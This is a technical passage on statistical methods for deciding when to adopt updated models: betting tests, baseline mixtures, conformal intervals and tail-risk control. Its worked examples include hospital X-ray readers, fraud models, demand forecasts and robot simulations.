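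All the comparisons with the incumbent use the sequence of cases that actually occurred. That is harmless for the hospital as long as a reading does not change which X-rays come later. But a coding agent's work can affect later tasks. If the candidate leaves a hidden fault in a shared program, the incumbent may fail on the next task because of it, and the mixture will count that failure against the incumbent. The bound of 1.12 still holds on that sequence, but the incumbent working alone might have had easier tasks and done much better. Mixing the two models' decisions can't reveal this difference. The operator could instead give each model its own copy of the program for a long stretch of work and compare the totals, but this would produce far fewer observations.

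### Rare and severe harm

The usefulness of a bound on total loss depends on how the loss is scaled. The proofs require losses between 0 and 1, so the worst possible outcome has to count as 1. If that outcome is a missed collapsed lung, and it is 1,000 times as serious as a false alarm, then a false alarm counts as 0.001. The allowance of 1.12 is then equivalent to 1,120 false alarms or slightly more than one missed collapsed lung.

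An average gain can also hide a loss for some patients. A candidate that is two points better for 95% of patients and 20 points worse for the other 5% is 0.9 points better on average, so it would eventually receive nearly all the decisions. The hospital could run a separate mixture, with its own allowance, for each group it knows about. Prinster and colleagues similarly note that their guarantee covers the average over situations and does not show that a particular action is safe in a particular situation.

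## What the guarantees mean on stochastic, drifting and adversarial data

A baseline mixture limits extra loss on any sequence of outcomes, whereas the error limit of a betting test depends on expected values. A betting test still works on data that are far from independent draws from one distribution, but what an approval means then depends on the exact null hypothesis and how the gambler sets the stakes.

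### What an adversary may choose

The paired gate does not need independent cases. It tests the conditional null hypothesis that the expected paired difference on the next case, given the past, is never positive. An adversary may study the whole record and the gambler's next stake before choosing the distribution of the next outcome. If every choice keeps this conditional mean at or below zero, the chance that wealth ever reaches 20 is still at most 5%.

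Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, use this freedom to build alarms for autonomous agents. In their example, an agent moves along a line of cells in the wind, and its model gives a range of 65% to 85% for the probability that a move reaches the intended cell. The true probability may change within this range after every step, for any reason. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.1 when the agent reaches the cell and by 0.4 when it slips has an expected factor of at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so wealth is not expected to grow. If the wind raises the true probability to 95%, the expected factor is 1.065, and the alarm goes off after about 67 such moves on average. Kurečka and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of null hypotheses of this kind, any alarm with a 5% limit has a betting alarm with the same limit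 that goes off at least as early on every sequence.

An adversary who controls the outcomes, and not only their probabilities, can defeat a gate. Suppose fraudsters know which payments a bank's two fraud models will disagree on, and which model will be right. They first send 17 disputed payments that the candidate gets right. At a stake of 0.2, the wealth is then 1.2¹⁷, or about 22, and the bank switches to the candidate. The fraudsters then send only payments that the candidate gets wrong. This does not contradict Ville's inequality, because the candidate had an advantage on the first 17 payments. The error limit applies only to candidates that never had an advantage, so it does not cover one whose advantage ends after approval.

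A baseline mixture with η = 0.2 would handle this attack much better, provided the bank learns the correct answer for every payment. It would avoid about nine expected errors on the first 17 disputed payments and add about nine afterward, however long the attack continued.

### Better on average or only at times

The conditional null hypothesis is false if the candidate has a better expected score in any period, even if it is worse overall. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), by Choe and Ramdas, gives the example of a forecaster whose expected score is 0.1 better than a rival's every Sunday and 1 worse on every other day, which makes it 0.84 worse per day on average. A gambler who bets only on Sundays will still eventually become rich, and the test will reject the hypothesis that the first forecaster is never better.

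Choe and Ramdas therefore distinguish two null hypotheses. Under the strong (conditional) null, the first forecaster has no expected advantage at any time. Under the weak null, its average expected advantage up to any time is zero or less. The weak null is harder to reject because it allows the first forecaster an expected advantage at some times, as long as earlier expected disadvantages offset it.

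Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, developed betting tests of the strong hypothesis, with stakes that may change from day to day. They point out that rejecting this hypothesis shows only that a new method beats the old one "at least in some situations". In their study of rain forecasts at four European airports, a flexible statistical method and a simpler regression had the same average Brier score, 0.121, for forecasts three days ahead at Zurich. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The e-value against the claim that the simpler method was always at least as good was 31.9, above the usual threshold of 20, but a conventional test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.44. Both results can be correct, because the betting test staked more on some days than on others,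 and the flexible method may have been better on the days with larger stakes.

An operator can use this by choosing the situations before seeing the outcomes. Henzi and Ziegel's method allows a test that bets only when a stated condition holds, such as a forecast of heavy rain. The hospital could bet only on weekend X-rays and, if the test succeeds, use the candidate only on weekends.

### A fixed stake also tests the running average

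If the hospital wants to use the same model every day, it needs evidence against the weak null hypothesis. Betting a fixed stake provides this evidence with the same wealth formula.

Let μₜ be the conditional mean of the paired difference on case t. The weak null hypothesis is that μ₁ + … + μₜ is at most 0 for every t. With a constant stake λ below 1, the expected value of the factor 1 + λXₜ, given the past, is 1 + λμₜ. Dividing each factor by its expected value gives

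Nₜ = Wₜ / [(1 + λμ₁) × … × (1 + λμₜ)],

which is a martingale that starts at 1. Because 1 + x is never more than eˣ, the product in the denominator is at most

e^(λ(μ₁ + … + μₜ)) ≤ 1.

The wealth Wₜ therefore never exceeds Nₜ. By Ville's inequality, Nₜ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and so does the wealth. The operator does not need to know the conditional means, since they appear only in the proof.

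The argument extends to a mixture of fixed stakes. Each account has its own denominator, which is at most 1, so the total wealth is at most a weighted average of martingales, which is itself a martingale.

Nₜ is a martingale whether or not the null hypothesis is true, so it also gives a lower bound on the candidate's lead. With probability at least 95%, Nₜ always stays below 20, and then the sum of conditional means is always more than ln(Wₜ/20)/λ. If the wealth reaches 100 at a stake of 0.2, the candidate's expected lead so far is more than (ln 5)/0.2, or about eight errors.

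Choe and Ramdas use a different formula for the weak hypothesis. For differences between −1 and 1, their e-process is

exp(λ(X₁ + … + Xₜ) − ψ(λ)Vₜ), where ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4.

Here λ is a fixed number below one half, and Vₜ is the sum of the squared gaps between each difference and a prediction of it, such as the average of the earlier differences. For the candidate that wins 60% of the disputed cases, this formula needs about 183 disputed pairs with the best λ, compared with 149 for the gambler with the best fixed stake. Choe and Ramdas also derive an interval, valid at all times, for the average advantage to date. They note that this average can change direction, so a single test at a planned date may miss a period in which one forecaster was ahead.

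### How a changing stake can fail

The proof for the weak hypothesis breaks down if the stake varies. Suppose the candidate wins 40% of the first 100 disputed pairs and 60% of the next 100, so the conditional mean is −0.2 and then +0.2. The running sum falls to −20 and climbs back to 0, so it never exceeds 0 and the weak null hypothesis is true throughout. A gambler who stakes nothing on the first 100 pairs and 0.2 on the next 100 has an expected wealth of

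(1 + 0.2 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰ = 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50,

although an e-value's expected value can be at most 1. The chance that this gambler's wealth reaches 20 is roughly 40%, eight times the intended limit.

With a fixed stake of 0.2, the expected wealth would be 0.96¹⁰⁰ × 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 0.85, because the gains in the good stretch don't fully make up for the losses in the bad one. The changing stake avoids those losses and keeps the later gains. In the proof, the exponent becomes the sum of λₜμₜ, which can be positive even when the sum of μₜ is not.

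Some common methods bet almost exactly this way. A stake fitted to the last 50 disputed cases would fall to zero in the bad stretch and rise in the good one. A gambler who starts after the bad stretch is equivalent to one who staked nothing until then, so a restarted test with a fixed stake gives evidence about the average since the restart, not since the trial began. The aGRAPA rule fitted to the whole record would usually bet little in this example, but the proof does not cover that rule either.

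None of this affects tests of the conditional null hypothesis. A hospital that uses learned stakes can conclude that the candidate had an advantage at some point, but it needs fixed stakes or a mixture of them to conclude that the candidate has been better on average so far.

### Coin betting for a long-run target

Betting can also be used without a null hypothesis or probabilities. For example, an electricity company may publish an interval around each demand forecast and want 10% of outcomes to fall outside it. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference by Betting*, Podkopaev, Xu and Lee (2024) let a gambler's bets determine the width of the interval. The gambler's wealth is used to adjust the interval, not to measure evidence.

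The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets an amount of money equal to the interval's radius, its half-width. If the outcome falls outside the interval, which counts as a miss, the gambler gains 0.9 times the bet. Otherwise the gambler loses 0.1 times the bet. The radius for the next forecast is the current wealth multiplied by the stake

λₜ₊₁ = (misses so far − 0.1t)/(t + 1).

The numerator is the number of misses above the target. The radius starts at 0, so the first outcome is almost certainly a miss. The stake then becomes 0.9/2 = 0.45, the wealth is still 1, and the next radius is 0.45. After a second miss, the wealth is 1.405, the stake is 0.6 and the radius is 0.84. If the third outcome falls inside the interval, the radius drops to 0.56. A longer run of misses makes the wealth grow exponentially, so the radius, which is 4.3 after five straight misses, can quickly reach the scale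 of the errors.

Podkopaev and colleagues prove by contradiction that the miss rate approaches the target on any sequence if the forecast errors never exceed some fixed bound, which the operator does not need to know. The radius is the stake times the wealth. It cannot grow forever, because once it is larger than every possible error, there are no misses, and the stake and the wealth fall. But if the miss rate kept returning to values a fixed distance from the target, the betting rule would make the wealth grow exponentially, and the radius would grow forever. Without a bound on the errors, an adversary could cause a miss every time by putting each outcome just outside the interval.

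The usual alternative adds a fixed step to the radius after a miss and subtracts a smaller step after a success. The operator has to match the step size to the scale of the errors. In a test on electricity demand in New South Wales, a poorly chosen step produced intervals almost 70% wider than those from betting. The next table shows the share of outcomes that fell inside the interval in two of the experiments, where the target was 90%. The stock figures are averages over five companies.

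| Data | Betting | Fixed step | Shrinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand, one period ahead | 89.1% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
| Electricity demand, five periods ahead | 88.9% | 89.8% | 89.2% |
| Stock prices, one day ahead | 84.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| Stock prices, five days ahead | 84.6% | 85.4% | 76.3% |

In a simulation with two sudden changes in 2,000 steps, the betting method of Podkopaev and colleagues covered about 88% of the outcomes, against a target of 90%. They acknowledge that it can fall short of the target in a finite sample. Well-tuned fixed step sizes usually came slightly closer to 90%, so the advantage of betting is that it needs no tuning.

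### Why a long-run average permits bad stretches

A miss rate of 10% over 10,000 forecasts allows 1,000 misses, and all of them could fall in the same month. Podkopaev and colleagues note that a method could also meet this target with useless intervals, by giving an empty interval 10% of the time and the entire range of possible outcomes otherwise. They rule out such methods with a second guarantee, which limits how much worse the interval radii perform than the best constant radius chosen in hindsight.

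The fixed-step method shows how long a bad stretch can last. With a step size η and a target of 10%, each case changes the radius by η × (miss − 0.1), where "miss" is 1 or 0. Adding up these changes over any stretch of cases gives

misses − 0.1 × cases = (final radius − initial radius)/η.

If the errors lie between 0 and 1 and η is 0.05, the radius stays within a range of width 1.05, so no stretch of forecasts can have more than 21 misses beyond the target number. The company could still have 23 misses in a row. A smaller step of 0.005 keeps the radius steadier, but the excess can then reach 201 misses, so 1,000 consecutive forecasts could include 301 misses instead of 100.

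*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) shows that capping a control setting, a common safeguard, can break this identity. In its example, a ride-sharing platform wants a stated share of requests to succeed while contacting as few drivers as possible. The platform raises the setting after each failure and lowers it after each success. Many algorithms cap such a setting to keep it within limits, but the cap discards part of the record of failures, and the success rate can then stay below the target permanently. The paper's method leaves the setting uncapped and contacts every driver when it gets too high, which guarantees success and brings the setting down again. The success-rate guarantee holds on any sequence, but the guarantee of contacting few drivers requires independent draws from one distribution.

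They also point out that a long-run guarantee neither implies nor follows from a guarantee for each case. A forecaster who repeatedly gives the full range nine times and then an empty interval misses exactly 10% of the time in the long run, but is certain to miss every tenth case. Another forecaster might decide at random, once at the start, whether to give the full range forever (with probability 90%) or empty intervals forever (with probability 10%). Each forecast then has a 90% chance of success, but the long-run miss rate is either 0% or 100%.

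Long-run control is possible even when the operator sees only some of the true labels. Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, consider a system that outputs a set of possible labels and learns the true label only if the set contains it. The adversary may respond to the system's past choices. They prove that the miss rate exceeds its target by no more than the average regret plus a term that shrinks with time. They also describe earlier methods that control the miss rate over shorter intervals as well as the whole run, which suit an operator who cannot tolerate a high miss rate even for a month.

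### Controlling the worst losses

The average loss can meet its target even when a few outcomes do severe harm. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead controls the average of the worst losses, a standard measure in finance called the conditional value-at-risk. For example, if eight of a language model's ten answers have a toxicity score of 0 and the other two score 0.4 and 0.8, the overall average is 0.12, but the average of the worst fifth is 0.6.

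The tail average is harder to control because one new loss can change which earlier losses belong to the worst group. Chen and colleagues use a known formula that turns it into an ordinary average. For the worst 15% of losses, choose a cutoff c and replace each loss R with

c + max(R − c, 0)/0.15.

For any fixed c, the average of these replaced losses is at least the tail average, and the best c makes the two equal. The algorithm learns c from past losses, with a penalty that keeps c from moving too far too soon. A second rule makes the system screen its answers more strictly when the replaced loss is above the target and more leniently otherwise. Both updates use online optimization and do not involve coin betting.

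On any sequence of bounded losses, the tail average over the whole run exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, where T is the number of rounds. For ordinary averages, the excess usually shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T. The constant is also large, so with losses between 0 and 1 and a target of 0.1 for the worst 15%, the proven limit is still above 0.25 after 10,000 rounds.

In the experiments, the tail average stayed much closer to the target than this. Chen and colleagues screened answers from a small Llama model while the share of toxic answers stayed steady, rose over time or jumped at random. The tail average remained near 0.1 in all three cases, whereas a fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples rejected far more answers than necessary. The "human" toxicity scores came from a second scoring model, so the experiments do not show how well the method controls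 harm as judged by people.

A second experiment divided money between US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025. The tail average in rolling 180-day windows was close to its 1% target over the whole period. It rose during the dot-com crash, the 2008 financial crisis and the turbulence after 2020, and the algorithm reduced its stock holdings in response to the losses. These increases were modest according to Chen and colleagues, but came when investors most needed protection.

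### The same change under different rules

To see how gates and baseline mixtures respond to a change, suppose the hospital's models disagree on 600 X-rays. The candidate is right on 60% of the first 300. The hospital then installs a new scanner, and the candidate is right on only 40% of the other 300. Each model therefore makes 300 errors on these 600 X-rays. The following figures assume a stake of 0.2 and wealth that follows its average path.

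A one-time gate approves the candidate near pair 149. The candidate saves about 30 errors before the change and adds 60 afterward, so the hospital ends up with about 30 more errors than if it had kept the incumbent. The approval was correct when the hospital made it, but a one-time gate can't reverse it. In roughly one run in ten, the gate would by chance not approve the candidate before the change.

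A baseline mixture gives the candidate 99% of the decisions by pair 300. After the change, the candidate's share falls, and the two models have equal shares again about 76 pairs later. The mixture avoids about 44 errors in the first half and adds about 15 in the second, for a net reduction of about 29.

The hospital can also add a reverse test, in which a new gambler bets that the incumbent is better than the approved candidate. If this gambler starts right after the approval, its wealth falls to about 0.0001 by pair 300 and would need about 600 more pairs to reach 20. If the hospital happens to restart the gambler exactly at the change, the reverse test succeeds 149 pairs later, and the hospital ends level with the incumbent. Restarting 50 pairs after the change leaves the hospital about 10 errors behind. The hospital already trusts the incumbent, so it might accept weaker evidence for going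 back. With a threshold of 4, the test would take about 69 pairs after a restart at the change and leave the hospital about 16 errors ahead, but the chance of wrongly abandoning a good candidate could be as high as 25% for each restart.

Reversing the order of the two halves changes the ranking. The table shows how many errors each rule saves compared with keeping the incumbent throughout. "Restarted at the change" means that at pair 300 the hospital restarts whichever test is running.

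| Rule | Candidate wins 60%, then 40% | Candidate wins 40%, then 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gate | −30 | 0 |
| Gate with reverse test, restarted at the change | 0 | +30 |
| Baseline mixture | +29 | −1 |
| Baseline mixture, restarted every 100 pairs | +23 | +23 |

When the bad half comes first, the ordinary mixture reduces the candidate's weight too far for it to recover in time. Restarting the mixture solves this problem with little added risk. Over six periods of 100 pairs, the restarted mixture is expected to make at most 6.7 more errors than the incumbent on any data.

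The distinction between the two null hypotheses also matters in the second ordering. The restarted gate approves the candidate near pair 449, when the candidate is better on current cases but still has more total errors than the incumbent. This approval is correct under the conditional null hypothesis but false under the running-average one. The hospital should care about current cases if the new scanner is permanent, but the average over a full year is a better guide if the candidate's advantage is seasonal.

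The final table compares the methods, with a 5% error limit for the gates and η = 0.2 for the mixture.

| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with learned stakes | The gambler sets each stake before seeing the result | At most a 5% chance of approving a candidate that never has an expected advantage | Approves a candidate that is better only at times |
| Gate with a fixed stake or a mixture of fixed stakes | The stakes and weights never change | At most a 5% chance of approving a candidate that has never been ahead on average | Reacts slowly when a candidate improves after a bad stretch |
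| Gate with restarts | As for the gate, within each period | A 5% limit for each period | False approvals accumulate, and a poorly timed restart delays detection |
| Baseline mixture | The operator sees both models' losses, each between 0 and 1 | At most 1.12 more expected errors than the incumbent on any sequence | Gives no protection if the incumbent itself gets worse |
| Coin betting for a threshold | Forecast errors have some upper limit | The miss rate approaches the target on any sequence | Misses can cluster in bad stretches |
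| Tail-risk control | Losses are bounded, and the strictest setting gives the lowest loss | The average of the worst losses approaches or falls below the target on any sequence | The proven limit tightens slowly, and losses can rise in a crisis |

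## How many good updates strict gates turn away

A gate can reject a good update for four reasons. Its share of the error budget may be too small, its test may use evidence inefficiently, the trial may end too soon, or its null hypothesis may count harmless updates as errors. Each cause has its own remedy, and a remedy for the wrong cause helps little.

### One small improvement at five error limits

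Wu and colleagues calculated how often their gate would approve a candidate with an average gain of 0.10 per pair. Every pair in their model is disputed, so this candidate wins 55% of them. For the hospital, whose models disagree on 8% of X-rays, that would be an advantage of 0.8 percentage points. The operator checks the wealth after 32, 128 and 512 pairs, and the trial ends at the last check, after about 6,400 X-rays.

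The gambler either stakes 0.2 throughout or uses an equal mixture of six stakes from 1/64 to 1/2. The calculation tracks the probability of every possible number of wins and removes the trials that cross the threshold at each check, so it has no simulation error. The last column of the table gives the highest power any test could have with the same error limit and 512 pairs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test here waits for all 512 results and approves the candidate if it has enough wins. A test that stops earlier uses only some of the results, so it cannot have more power.

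| Error limit | Wealth needed | Fixed stake of 0.2 | Mixture of six stakes | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for each update | 20 | 28.7% | 25.6% | 73.3% |
| 5% for the whole sequence, 1st update | 40 | 23.6% | 17.5% | 62.0% |
| 5% for the whole sequence, 2nd update | 120 | 15.1% | 8.2% | 44.8% |
| 5% for the whole sequence, 10th update | 2,200 | 4.6% | 1.7% | 14.6% |
| 5% for the whole sequence, 40th update | 32,800 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 4.0% |

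At the 5% limit, the betting test wastes a lot of evidence, because a better test could find this improvement more than twice as often. The candidate wins about 282 of 512 pairs on average. The best test requires about 275 wins, while the betting test with a fixed stake requires 290 at the final check. By the tenth update, the error limit is so small that any test capped at 512 pairs would usually miss the improvement. The best test then requires about 294 wins and the betting test 301.

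The stake of 0.2 is twice the Kelly stake for this candidate. Halving it would raise the chance of approval at the 5% limit to about 43% at the final check alone, but would lower the chance at the tenth update's limit from about 4.6% to 1%. Only a candidate on a lucky run can pass at that stricter limit, and a larger stake earns more from such a run. The mixture does poorly for a related reason. Its three smallest stakes hold half the money but grow too slowly to help within 512 pairs. A mixture protects against a bad choice of stake over a long trial, but it substantially reduces the chance of approval when the trial is short and the threshold is high.

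Wu and colleagues' procedure also screens each candidate before opening a trial, requiring it to win at least three of four pairs. The screen saves error budget, but a candidate with a 55% win rate passes it only 39.1% of the time. With the fixed stake, that candidate's overall chance of passing both the screen and the trial is 11.2% at the 5% limit and 1.8% at the tenth update's limit.

### What the lifetime budget cost in 2,000 runs

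These calculations come from simulated runs of 40 proposals each. On average, 25% of the proposals brought a strong gain, 20% a weak gain of 0.05, 30% no change, and 25% a loss of 0.10. The table compares a 5% limit for each update with a 5% budget for the whole run. It covers the two settings where earlier approvals did not affect the quality of later proposals.

| Strong gain | Error limit | Runs with a false approval | Good updates approved per run | Good updates not approved per run | Pairs used per run |
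|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Each update | 3.95% | 1.30 | 16.4 | 6,524 |
| 0.10 | Whole run | 0.15% | 0.32 | 17.4 | 6,737 |
| 0.25 | Each update | 3.95% | 5.36 | 12.4 | 5,960 |
| 0.25 | Whole run | 0.15% | 5.03 | 12.7 | 7,135 |

With strong gains of 0.10, the per-update limit led to false approvals in 79 of the 2,000 runs, but only one of those runs included a harmful one. The lifetime budget cut the 79 runs to three and prevented the harmful approval, but it also lost nearly 2,000 good updates across all the runs. The average total improvement at the end of a run fell by about three-quarters, from 0.121 to 0.031.

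The budget did much less harm when the strong gains were 0.25. It turned away 6% of the good updates that the per-update limit approved, and the final improvement fell by about 4%. At this gain, log wealth grows by 0.030 per pair, so reaching even the tenth update's threshold of 2,200 takes only about 254 pairs on average.

The lifetime budget explains only part of the lost improvement. The per-update gate also failed to approve about 93% of good proposals with strong gains of 0.10. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to the screen, the fixed stake and the cap on pairs, as well as to the error budget. They warn that the number of unapproved proposals does not measure lost performance, since a similar improvement may come up again later.

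Strict gates did better in Wu and colleagues' numerical-integration task, where an update changes how finely a routine divides each of 36 integrals. Under the simple rule, which made false approvals in 76.5% of the runs, the final routine solved 75.8% of the problems on average. With either error limit, the gate made no false approvals in 2,000 runs, and the final routine solved an average of 77.7%. A routine that never changed solved 47.2%.

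The two-point gain required about nine times as many paired evaluations, 2,848 per run under the lifetime budget instead of 320. The per-update limit did equally well with 2,634. At a stricter accuracy requirement, the simple rule made no errors and all three methods reached 61.0%, so the extra evaluations brought no benefit. These results come from a small set of problems on which many of the changes made a large difference, so good changes were easy to detect.

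### Missed opportunities in a robot simulation

Counting refused candidates can exaggerate the harm a gate does, because an operator who receives four good candidates at once needs only one. Ma and Wu (2026) instead count missed opportunities by round in *When Validation Stops Learning*, a preprint about robots and simulated agents that learn a series of tasks. An opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate truly meets every requirement, and the gate misses that opportunity if it adopts no such candidate. A gate that adopts one of four good candidates has therefore not missed an opportunity.

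This measure requires knowing the candidates' true performance, which an operator seldom does. Ma and Wu could calculate it because their agent was a simple simulation that pushes an object with a single action. After each run, they tested every candidate on all 4,096 starting positions for each task and withheld the results from the learning process.

The agent began with two tasks and learned eight more, one per round. A candidate was acceptable if it raised the success rate on the new task by at least five percentage points and lowered it by no more than five points on any earlier task. The 32 runs had 256 rounds in total, of which 233 offered an opportunity. The next table shows the results of applying three gates to the same candidates. An episode is one attempt at a task by one model, so each paired comparison uses two episodes.

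| Gate | Updates admitted, 2,000 episodes per round | Updates admitted, 20,000 episodes per round | Opportunities missed, 2,000 episodes | Opportunities missed, 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0 | 0 | 233 | 233 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 | 195 | 233 | 38 |
| Paired | 81 | 229 | 152 | 4 |

None of the gates admitted an unacceptable update. The Hoeffding gate admitted nothing because its margin of error depends on the range of possible differences, from −1 to 1, and not on how often the models disagree. Even if an update leaves an old skill unchanged, this gate needs 4,229 pairs to confirm that the loss is no more than five points. The first round requires three comparisons, or 25,374 episodes, which is more than the larger budget allowed.

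The paired gate sets separate limits on the share of pairs the candidate wins and the share it loses. When the two models never disagree, 117 pairs are enough for the same confirmation. The empirical Bernstein gate uses the observed variance, so it also needs less data when the models rarely disagree, but it still needs more than the paired gate.

The paired gate's requirements still grew as the agent learned more tasks. In the fourth round it had to make six comparisons, so a budget of 2,000 episodes provided 166 pairs for each, but by then confirming an unchanged skill took 185. From that round onward no candidate could pass, however good it was, so the gate could admit at most 96 of the 256 updates.

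Ma and Wu also let each gate's decisions determine which model the agent trained next. With 2,000 episodes per round, the paired gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities and the agent finished with a success rate of 59.6%. When updates were trained on a mixture of old and new examples, an agent that adopted all of them reached 100% and forgot nothing. The gate only lowered the success rate here, because the training method was already reliable. But when updates were trained on the new task alone, an agent that adopted all of them finished at 28.1%, below the 31.4% of an agent that never updated.

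The simulation favors the paired gate because one candidate in each round is designed to leave the old skills unchanged. Updates to a large model may change many more decisions, which would require more pairs. Ma and Wu did not test physical robots, and their gates use fixed sample sizes instead of betting.

### Tests that waste less evidence

A sharper test can recover some of the lost power without weakening the error limit. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares tests on 100 normally distributed observations whose true mean is 0.3 standard deviations above zero. A conventional test has 91% power. A likelihood-ratio test that the operator can check at any time has 79% power if the operator knows the true mean, and 47% if the operator has to estimate it from the data.

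An operator can check the data at any time and provably keep the conventional test's full power at a chosen maximum sample size. After each case, the operator calculates the probability under the null hypothesis that the final test will approve the candidate, given the results so far. Dividing this probability by its starting value gives a wealth that begins at 1 and has no expected growth under the null hypothesis.

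Suppose the hospital's final test approves a candidate that wins at least 26 of 40 disputed cases. A candidate only as good as the incumbent would do this 4.03% of the time. If the candidate has 22 wins after 30 cases, it needs four more in the last ten, and one only as good as the incumbent would get them with probability 82.8%. The wealth is the ratio of these two probabilities, 0.828/0.0403, or about 20.5, so the hospital can approve the candidate ten cases early. A candidate that reaches 26 wins on the last case finishes with a wealth of 1/0.0403, or about 24.8, so it passes too. A gambler who staked 0.5 throughout would finish the same 26 wins and 14 losses with only 2.3.

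In return, the hospital has to fix the maximum number of cases in advance. A candidate that finishes with 25 wins leaves a wealth of zero, so the hospital cannot extend the trial. It can switch to a new trial before then, because Koning and van Meer show that the current probability can serve as the new trial's error limit. With 19 wins after 30 cases, this probability is 17.2%. The hospital could stop there and test the same candidate on new patients at that error limit, and the overall chance of false approval would still be at most 4.03%.

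To use this method, the operator must also know the distribution of the remaining results under the null hypothesis. If each result is a win or a loss, the worst case is a fair coin. If results are scored as losses on a finer scale, the operator would have to assume or simulate a distribution, whereas a betting test needs only bounds on those losses.

In the preprint *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) use the same probability but set the approval threshold by simulation. Their test had 91% power in their main example, compared with 90% for the conventional test and 44% for a representative e-process. It needed a maximum sample about 2% larger than the conventional test's, but its average sample was typically about a quarter smaller when the effect was real.

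These comparisons stop every test at about the same maximum number of observations, which puts a test that can continue at a disadvantage. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) gives an example in which a conventional test needs 2,676 observations for 95% power. The paper's anytime-valid test has 73% power if the operator checks the result only at 2,676 observations. If the operator can stop earlier or continue longer, the test uses fewer observations on average and misses fewer real effects.

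A sharper test could raise the chance of finding the improvement in the tenth update from 4.6% to at most 14.6%, the best possible power in Wu and colleagues' calculation.

### More cases and cheaper labels

Raising power further without loosening the error limit requires more evidence. For the candidate that wins 55% of disputed pairs, the best fixed-sample test needs about 620 such pairs for 80% power at the 5% limit, 1,730 at the tenth update's limit and 2,350 at the fortieth's. At the hospital, collecting 1,730 disputed pairs takes about 21,600 X-rays, and patients go without the improvement during the trial.

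Expensive trials can also discourage developers from proposing good updates. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a drug developer who pays for a trial in stages and gives up when continuing no longer seems worth the cost. The regulator approves the drug if the accumulated e-value reaches a threshold, and then refunds part of the trial's cost. In simulations based on antibiotic development, this arrangement increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard non-sequential trials. The study does not cover model updates, but their developers may face a similar choice, and a count of missed opportunities would not include updates that nobody proposed.

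An automated grader can reduce the number of human labels. Park and colleagues give an approximation for the labels a betting test needs to confirm that a model's risk is below a limit, when the permitted chance of error is δ:

2 × ln(1/δ) × (1 + variance/gap²).

When the gap between the true risk and the limit is small, halving the variance roughly halves the number of labels needed. Correcting human labels with an accurate grader's scores lowers the variance, but a poor grader can raise it.

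The R-AutoEval+ method therefore divides the gambler's money among ten accounts that rely on the grader to different degrees, from not at all to fully. It gives more weight to the accounts that have grown most. In an illustration, the weights settled near 90% reliance for a grader that was right 99% of the time, 50% for one that was right 90% of the time, and zero for one that was right 70% of the time. In experiments with 100 to 300 human-labeled questions and an accurate grader, the method found smaller acceptable versions of a Llama model than testing with human labels alone did. With a poor grader, it did about as well as testing with human labels alone.

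Dividing the money among ten accounts can lower log wealth by up to ln 10, or about 2.30, which matters most in a short trial. The proof that the method never needs more labels applies only when the permitted chance of error is very small. Park and colleagues tested each model against a fixed limit, so their experiments do not show how well the method would work for the paired gate, where the grader would have to predict which model is right on the disputed cases.

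### Tolerating harmless updates and looser limits

Most of the errors in the simulations with small gains were harmless, so an operator might want to count only harmful approvals as errors. To do that, the operator has to tolerate a specific, nonzero loss. Changing the null hypothesis from "no better" to "strictly worse" would not help, because no test can distinguish a candidate that is exactly equal from one that is worse by a millionth.

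Suppose the operator sets a noninferiority margin of 0.05, which means tolerating an average loss of up to 0.05 per disputed pair. The candidate with a gain of 0.10 is then 0.15 above the boundary, and with 512 pairs the best possible power at the tenth update's limit rises from 14.6% to about 53%. However, at a 5% limit the same test would approve a candidate with no advantage about 30% of the time, and small losses could accumulate over many updates. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the margin as a change of objective rather than a more powerful test of the original one.

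Another option is to keep the strict null hypothesis and return to a 5% limit for each update. For the candidate with a gain of 0.10, this raises the power of the fixed stake at the tenth update from 4.6% to 28.7%. It also keeps approvals from eventually ending, as they do under a lifetime budget when the evidence in each trial is bounded. But the operator gives up any useful limit on the chance of at least one false approval over a long sequence. The low error rates in the simulations do not replace that limit, because they depended on the screen, the cautious test and a run of only 40 proposals. Limiting the false discovery rate is a compromise, but it can also be too cautious. PACE's variant of this approach missed the planted improvement at its strictest setting.

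### Using a candidate before it passes

A baseline mixture can benefit from an improvement too small for a gate to confirm in time. Suppose the hospital starts the 55% candidate with η = 0.2. On the average path, the candidate's share of the decisions barely changes, but in many runs it rises. Over 512 disputed pairs, the mixture would avoid roughly 17 of the 51 errors that the candidate would avoid if it made every decision. A gate at the tenth update's limit would avoid almost none, because it rarely approves this candidate, and then usually only at the final check.

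With the mixture, the hospital loses the protection of testing candidates before they affect patients. A run of 40 bad candidates could add about 45 expected errors. The mixture also doesn't certify that any particular candidate is better.

No published study appears to have run a betting gate and a baseline mixture that protects the incumbent on the same updates. The closest is Feng's comparison of repeated t-tests with MarkovHedge, the strategy based on recent losses. Each did better in some simulations, but the t-tests did better on both real datasets. MarkovHedge abstained too often on the intensive-care data and approved new versions too cautiously on the Yelp reviews.

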